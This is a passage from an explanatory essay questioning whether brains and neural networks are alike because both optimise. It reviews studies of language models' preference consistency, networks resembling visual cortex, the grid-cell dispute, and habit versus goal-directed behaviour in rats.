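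They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking for each choice 20 times and swapping the order of the options half the time. If a model prefers cleaner rivers, it should not choose the river less often as the river's condition improves. For example, the sequence would pass if the model chose the river over a new library 2, 4, 7, 10, 12, 15 and 18 times out of 20. If the fifth number were 9, the sequence would fail because 9 is lower than the 10 before it.

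Only 59.5% of sequences passed on average across 16 versions of language models, although the models nearly always chose the higher step when comparing two steps directly. A model might therefore prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the library, and the library to step 5. No fixed ranking fits these choices. A single small dip is weaker evidence, because a model whose utilities vary slightly would sometimes produce one.

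Turning on reasoning, so that a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, usually helped:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GLM-4.5 got worse, however, and larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, also did better than GPT-5.4, scoring 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may make its preferences more coherent, but they didn't test this.

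These scores are hard to compare because one-sided choices make the test easier to pass. A model that always chose the library would get a perfect score for that sequence, because its result would stay at 0 out of 20 and never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically clear rise from step to step, at 58.0%. Reasoning also reduced that share for all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more one-sided choices, which can be sensible.

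The models' choices followed a pattern despite their reversals. A curve that never fell fitted most sequences closely, and knowing the step helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for personal freedom, so a utility function describes some of a model's preferences much better than others. Ajayi and colleagues did not run the test on people, so we can't say whether people would have done better.

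### Rankings that appear only in averages

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for circular choices between moral wrongs. They asked five models which of two acts was worse, such as being disloyal or causing someone physical pain. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, which varied in the severity of the acts and in which act came first. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, without letting it reason first.

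In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair. The model gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. A changing mixture of rankings, like the one that explained Priya's choices, could account for only 13 sets. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or whether a single ranking existed, in 26 of 30 cases.

Averaging hid most of this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Physical harm came first and disloyalty last, much as in an earlier study of people. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A utility function can therefore fit an average without fitting any of the sets of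 choices behind it, and the worms that passed GARP may be another example.

### Language models on economists' tests

Language models have done best on the budget tests that economists use for people. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But the tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so they were less demanding than they could have been.

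*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of four newer models. Each model made 25 choices about dividing 100 points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. In another 25 choices, it divided the points between itself and someone else. Each model repeated both sets of choices 100 times.

| | Two risky accounts | Sharing with someone else |
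|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Average scores in studies of people | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

The two smaller models became less consistent when Wang and colleagues put all 25 questions in one prompt or offered a fixed list of answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were just as consistent when all the questions were in one prompt. Asking the models to play people of different ages or occupations had no significant effect on their scores, although Andrews cites another study in which playing an expert made models substantially less consistent. In the main test, each model had access to its earlier answers, which may have helped it follow the same rule each time.

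Simple rules can get a perfect score of 1 here too. A one-line program that put every point in the account with the better rate would score 1. A program that put 50 points in each account whatever the rates would also score 1, because its choices fit a utility function that multiplies the two payouts together. Neither program would need to represent a preference or compare ways of dividing the points.

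More recent tests have checked other requirements of consistency. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models almost always ranked the investments transitively and rejected any that were worse than another in every respect. But the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options or added a third, plainly worse option. People's choices can show a similar effect, as in the example of the certain $3.

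Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model contains something that looks like a utility. Before it answers "A" or "B", it calculates a score $u$ for each possible token, and the probability of answering "A" is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{u_A/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers every token and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If "A" scores 2, "B" scores 1, the temperature is 1 and other tokens have negligible probability, the model answers "A" about 73% of the time. Researchers have to infer a person's utilities from choices, but they can read these scores directly from any model whose weights are public.

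The model computes a score for each answer and favours the highest, so these scores do cause its answers. But it produces every word this way. "Paris" gets the highest score after "The capital of France is", which doesn't mean the model prefers Paris to Lyon. Each score also belongs to a label in a particular prompt. If the score changes when the same investment moves from label A to label B, it isn't a fixed utility for the investment. The model is then like the version of Ruth who scored each dish differently depending on what else was on offer.

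Reasoning seems to affect both which utility function fits a model's choices and how well it fits. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning consistently made models more compliant with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Reasoning models also tended to choose the option with the highest average payoff, which would mean taking a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-token answer, and all twelve of their models avoided risk. The two studies used different models and tasks, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

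A small change in the instructions can also alter a model's attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues told a reasoning model to act mildly afraid, it stopped gambling altogether. Frightened people tend to avoid risks too, but they usually still respond to how much they could win. Buchanan and Foster changed a model's attitude to risk more permanently by training it to match a utility function they had chosen.

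### If a model passes a test that people fail

On the budget test, a utility function describes GPT-4o's choices better than most people's. If fitting a utility function were enough to make two systems alike, GPT-4o would be more like the one-line program than like the average Dutch participant in the study by Choi and colleagues. The model's closer fit is therefore a problem for anyone who bases the comparison with human minds on behaviour alone. It may show only that the model applied a rule without getting tired or distracted.

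Like Tan and colleagues, Andrews points out that consistent preferences can still be terrible, but thinks consistency tests are useful because researchers can generate any number of budget questions and check the answers without knowing which preferences the model ought to have. They could also use 1 minus the CCEI as a penalty in training. A model trained this way might pass the tests because its developers had optimised it for consistency, and its choices would then fit a utility function that nobody had selected.

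A consistency test is more informative if its results also predict something outside the test, as the Dutch participants' scores predicted wealth. Zhou and Ackerman instead tested whether what a model ranked highly was related to how well it worked, and did not find a link. A language model's stated preferences can therefore be more orderly than most people's but reveal less about what it will do next.

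## Whether a shared description makes brains and networks alike

Step 3 of the argument is that two systems that both fit the description "optimiser" do not differ deeply in that respect. This is trivially true if "in that respect" means only that both fit the description. The step adds something only if fitting the description is a reason to think the systems also work in similar ways.

### Marr's three levels

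The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) lists them as the goal of the computation, how the system achieves that goal, and how it does so physically. Suppose Nadia and an electronic till both add 17 and 25. Nadia adds the units, carries the 1 and adds the tens, while the till adds binary numbers. They compute the same sum, but by different procedures and in different materials. An old till with cogs, which added column by column and carried, would follow a procedure closer to Nadia's, though still in a different material.

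Marr also used the example of bird flight, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) repeats. Someone who studied only feathers would not learn how a wing produces lift. Knowing that lift keeps both a gull and a glider in the air is also not enough to work out which of them flaps. *Whither symbols* argues that, similarly, a theory made of symbols and rules could correctly describe the problem people are solving even if the brain solves it approximately, with something closer to a neural network.

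*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places an AI system's training objective, such as predicting the next token, at Marr's top level. The counterpart for people is the best solution to a problem they face in their environment. So when someone compares a brain and a network as optimisers, the likeness is usually at the top level, and the two may still use different procedures.

Some versions of the argument don't fully reach even that level. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) points out that Marr also wanted a top-level theory to explain why the goal suits the system and why the strategy makes sense. For example, addition suits a till because the bill should not depend on the order in which items are scanned. Fitting a utility function to someone's choices, as an economist might, doesn't provide this kind of explanation.

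### Brains and networks as products of fitting

In 2020 the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein made a strong general case that brains and networks are alike. In their view, both gradually fit a vast number of adjustable connections to a vast number of examples. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains roughly 50,000 neurons with perhaps 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or about 300 million synapses in all. Neither brains nor networks have to discover the rules behind the examples, just as evolution requires no understanding of organisms or their surroundings to fit one to the other.

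Hasson and colleagues illustrated this with a network of about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a wave, with horizontal positions between −5 and 5, then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. The network predicted new points within the training range about as well as the wave's formula would have, but its predictions outside that range were useless. They think the brain can get by in a similar way because everyday experience covers so many situations.

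This claim is better than the claim that both systems fit some utility function, because it can be tested. If it is right, brains and networks should both cope with new cases that lie among familiar ones and struggle with cases beyond them. But a person who recognises the wave can continue it indefinitely, and the three neuroscientists accepted that the networks of the time fell short on some high-level tasks. They also accepted that brains and networks can differ considerably in their wiring, learning rules and objectives. The remaining similarity is that both improve some objective step by step. In their account evolution does this too, and that is no reason to think that evolution and the visual cortex use the same procedure.

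### Networks that came to resemble visual cortex

Comparing the inside of a network with the inside of a brain gives more specific evidence. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded how 168 neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex responded to 5,760 pictures of objects, such as boats, chairs and faces, against cluttered backgrounds. They then showed the same pictures to thousands of artificial networks. For each network and neuron, they found the weighted sum of the network's outputs that best matched the neuron's responses to some pictures, and checked how well this sum predicted the neuron's responses to others.

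Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks whose designs the researchers optimised for recognising objects, without using the neural recordings. Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that matched people on a range of recognition tasks. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted responses in V4, the area that supplies most of the inferior temporal cortex's input from the rest of the cortex.

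This is good evidence that working on the same task can lead to similar internal signals, but the task alone did not explain the match. A hypothetical model given the right category every time predicted the neurons less well than the network did. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the match also depended on the network's layered structure, which engineers had borrowed from the brain. Daniel Bear, a researcher in Yamins's group, told Collins in *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain* that this borrowing makes the match "not entirely a coincidence", though still remarkably good.

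Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that as networks got better at labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, they also became better models of the inferior temporal cortex, but only up to about 70% accuracy. Above that, more accurate networks were worse models. In the researchers' own comparison of hundreds of networks, one from 2023 that outperformed people matched monkey neurons no better than one from 2019.

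The more accurate networks also seem to recognise objects differently from people. Linsley and colleagues had people play a game in which they highlighted the parts of a picture that helped them identify the object. The most accurate networks relied less on those parts and more on clues such as background textures and watermarks. Greater accuracy had stopped making networks more like brains, but when the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of pictures as people, the networks matched the monkeys' neurons better.

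*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also finds that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet are less like monkeys' visual areas. But *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares over 600 models with human brain activity and finds that better models match it more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Both results could be right, since the studies used different species and measures of similarity. Still, one can't assume a close match from good performance alone.

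### Why hard tasks might force a match

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect brains and networks to converge. Fewer networks can solve a hard task than an easy one, so any two that solve the hard task are more likely to be similar.

Their theorems relate two kinds of match, weak and strong. Suppose one network has two units with activities $x$ and $y$, while another has units with activities $x + y$ and $x - y$. Weighted sums can convert either pair into the other, so the networks match weakly. They don't match strongly, because neither unit in the first network corresponds to a single unit in the second.

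In many networks, a unit passes on its activity only if it is positive. If $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 2, the first network passes on 1 and 2. The second has activities of 3 and −1, so it passes on 3 and 0. The two networks have now lost different information. Yamins and Nayebi use this effect to prove that if two networks match weakly at two successive layers, the units that the task really uses must match strongly at the earlier layer. The share of the first network's units that match is at least

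$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer, and $m$ is the smallest number of useful units that a network of that general design needs there to solve the task. If the task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% must match. If the layer has 1,000, the guarantee falls to 8%. They also prove that when two networks solve a hard enough task with as few units as possible, a weak match at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones.

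Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable. Their argument is the best one for something like step 3, but its conditions are strict. The theorems concern artificial networks with similar layered designs and few spare units, and a brain may have many more neurons than a task requires. The argument also requires both systems to solve the same hard task economically, which is a stronger condition than both optimising something.

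### Navigating without grid cells

Navigation seemed to offer another example of convergence. Mammals can track their position by adding up their own movements, a process called path integration. The medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area that helps with this, contains grid cells. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches any of the points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several teams trained networks on path integration and reported that units like grid cells emerged.

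Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged these reports in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, varying the networks' design, the training method and the format of the position output. They counted a network as successful if its average error was under 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored highly on a standard measure of the grid pattern. Most of the networks learned to track their position, but few had even one such unit.

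Whether grid cells appeared depended most on the form in which the networks had to report their position. Grid cells did not appear in networks that had to output coordinates, or in networks whose outputs had to imitate simple place cells, which are most active at one location and gradually less active further away. They appeared when the outputs had to imitate place cells with a ring of suppressed activity around the centre, and only for a narrow range of shapes. When the researchers gave these imitation place cells a more realistic variety of sizes and locations, the networks still navigated accurately but had no grid cells. Even the networks that developed grid cells had only one grid spacing, which depended on a width the researchers had chosen, whereas an animal's grid cells have several.

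The 11,000 networks were not a representative sample, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings similar to those that had produced grid cells before. But this should have made grid cells more common, so it strengthens their conclusion. They point out that one objective can have several good solutions and that several objectives can share a solution. A network with the same objective as a brain may therefore use a different mechanism, and a network with a similar mechanism may not reveal the brain's objective.

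The study also raised a doubt about comparing networks with brains by means of weighted sums. Networks of this kind had predicted activity in one mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, even though they contained few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that some networks score well simply because their activity varies in more ways, which gives a weighted sum more to work with. They measured this by

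$$\text{effective dimensionality} = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}$$

where each $\lambda_r$ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. If a network's activity varies equally in four directions, the result is 4. If the amounts are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the result is only 1.6. Networks with higher scores on this measure did tend to predict the mouse recordings better, and other researchers found similar patterns for vision and hearing.

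Yamins and Nayebi reply that dimensionality can't account for the whole match in vision, because early layers best predict early visual areas and later layers best predict later ones. This is a good reply, but dimensionality could still raise the scores.

### The dispute over the grid-cell study

One of the teams that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised argued that theory can explain why grid cells appear. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that three different kinds of network developed triangular grids under the same two conditions. Each place cell's activity had to be suppressed in a ring around its preferred location, and the network's activity or connections could not be negative. According to their theory, the ring favours waves of a particular length, and the ban on negative values favours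 combining three such waves into a triangular pattern. The networks that learned path integration also fitted brain recordings better than hand-designed models did.

In a separate reply, the same team said that their theory already predicted what *No Free Lunch* had mistaken for fine-tuning. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that they objected to the choice of place cells because it built a grid-like pattern into what the network had to learn. One of the three networks in the theory received no information about movement, so path integration could not explain its grids. The two sides also disagreed about how sensitive the results were to place-cell width. The reply had shown grids for widths of 11 to 13 cm, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths of 8 to 20 cm, small changes could make the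 grids disappear.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and find something right on both sides. Needing special settings is not a fatal problem, they argue, because the brain could simply have those settings. The suppressed ring is a more serious one, because real place cells do not seem to have it. But grid cells do emerge reliably, in their view, when a network has to path-integrate, represent position accurately and respect biological limits such as low firing rates that can't be negative. (Dorrell helped to develop one of the theories that this conclusion favours.)

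The objective of navigating well doesn't determine the best way to represent location, because that also depends on how many neurons are available. For example, an animal that moves along a line of 12 places needs 12 cells if each place has its own. It could instead use seven, with a group of three cells that take turns as it moves, repeating every three places, and a group of four that repeat every four places. Each place then has its own pair of active cells. Path integration is still easy, because a step forward moves the activity in each group on by one cell. Dorrell and Whittington find that repeating patterns like this are best only when neurons are scarce. When there are more neurons than places to distinguish, a separate cell for each place is better.

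Even networks that develop grid cells may not use them as the brain does. Standard networks trained on path integration seem to rely instead on cells that respond to bands across the room, and they can navigate without their grid cells. In the brain, the evidence suggests that grid cells are part of the mechanism. Disrupting them in mice impaired path integration, and measured connections fit a model in which direction-sensitive cells push activity from one grid cell to the next. A brain and a network can therefore perform the same task well, and even contain similar-looking cells, yet use different procedures.

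This is strong evidence against inferring a mechanism from an objective, but it doesn't refute Yamins and Nayebi. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a hard enough task could force single units to match, and deny only that path integration is hard enough. The two sides disagree about how tightly real tasks constrain their solutions, which researchers have to establish one task at a time.

### Two rats and a lever

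Two brains can also differ in how they optimise. Suppose two rats learn that pressing a lever brings a food pellet. The pellet is worth 1 to each, and the effort of pressing takes away 0.1. Both learn to press whenever they can, which gives them 0.9 each time, the most they can get.

An experimenter then feeds both rats pellets away from the lever and makes the rats ill afterwards, so they come to dislike the pellets. When the rats return to the lever, the dispenser is empty, so they can't learn anything new from tasting the pellets. The first rat expects a pellet, which is now worth −1 to it, so pressing is worth −1.1 and it stops at once. The second rat has learned only to press when it sees the lever, and nothing has weakened this habit, so it keeps pressing. Psychologists have observed both kinds of behaviour in real rats.

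Both rats maximised reward during training, and someone who watched only the training could not have told them apart. In Marr's terms, they had solved the same problem by different procedures. The difference matters once conditions change, as it does for Friedman's billiards player on a tilted table. One could still describe the second rat as maximising its number of presses, but only after seeing what it did, as with Dewey's construction.

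Engineers can build networks of either kind. A network that has learned only a policy would keep choosing the lever, while one that predicts the result of each action and then rates that result would stop as soon as its rating of the pellets fell. In this respect, the first rat is more like the second network than like the other rat. Calling all four optimisers hides this difference, which exists among brains as well as among networks.

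### What step 3 can support

A defender of step 3 can use a loose description or a strict one. Two systems that share a description loose enough to fit anything may have nothing else in common. For example, a thrown stone fits the kind of description that Werbos borrowed from physics, and a worm's choices can satisfy GARP because of how it swings its head.

A strict description would be more informative. For example, the defender might claim that brains and networks both change their choices as soon as an outcome loses its value. The second rat does not fit this description, so learning that a system fits it tells us something about how the system works. But the defender could not infer that brains and networks fit it merely from the fact that both are optimisers, and would have to test them.

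Evidence that a brain and a network are alike in one way may not show that they are alike in others. Yamins and colleagues showed that a network's responses to pictures can resemble those of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. That resemblance is no reason to think that the network would weigh juice against effort as a monkey does, or that it learned to recognise objects the way the monkey did.

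Step 3 also does not address several other differences, including who sets the objective. Developers choose a network's loss function, while a person's objectives seem to come partly from evolution, partly from other people and partly from the person's own invention.

Another is whether the system can revise its objective. Lena can decide that juggling is no longer worth her time. The network with one weight could not decide that it would rather learn to add than to multiply. A language model can take on a new goal from its instructions, but this doesn't change the loss function that trained it. (Nor can Lena change what evolution selected her ancestors for, so a fair comparison has to match goals with goals and training with training.)

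Brains also keep learning while in use, which networks often don't. If the experimenter refilled the dispenser, the second rat would taste the pellets, dislike them and gradually stop pressing. A network with fixed weights and no memory would keep choosing the lever however bad the results were. A language model can respond to bad results it reads about during a conversation, but its weights stay the same unless its developers train it again. Engineers can build networks that keep learning, so this difference depends on how people use a network, not on whether it optimises.

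### What human inconsistency shows about networks

People's choices often fit no utility function, but language models can also change their preferences when someone reorders the options or adds a useless one. The contrast between people and networks is therefore much less clear when we compare their choices than when we compare people's choices with networks' training, which optimises an objective. Critics of the argument can make the opposite mistake by relying on the second comparison to conclude that people and networks are fundamentally different.

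Even a real difference in consistency would not show that brains and networks work differently. For example, a program might give tea a value of 6 and coffee a value of 5, then pick the drink with the higher value. It would always pick tea. If an engineer added a little random noise to the values before the comparison, the program would sometimes pick coffee. One utility function fits every choice the original program makes, while no strict ranking of the drinks fits all the noisy version's choices, even though the two programs are almost identical.

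Showing that networks are unlike people requires evidence about how they represent the world, choose or learn. For example, Linsley and colleagues' most accurate networks relied on watermarks and background textures. This reliance would be equally good evidence of a difference if every person's choices fitted a utility function perfectly.
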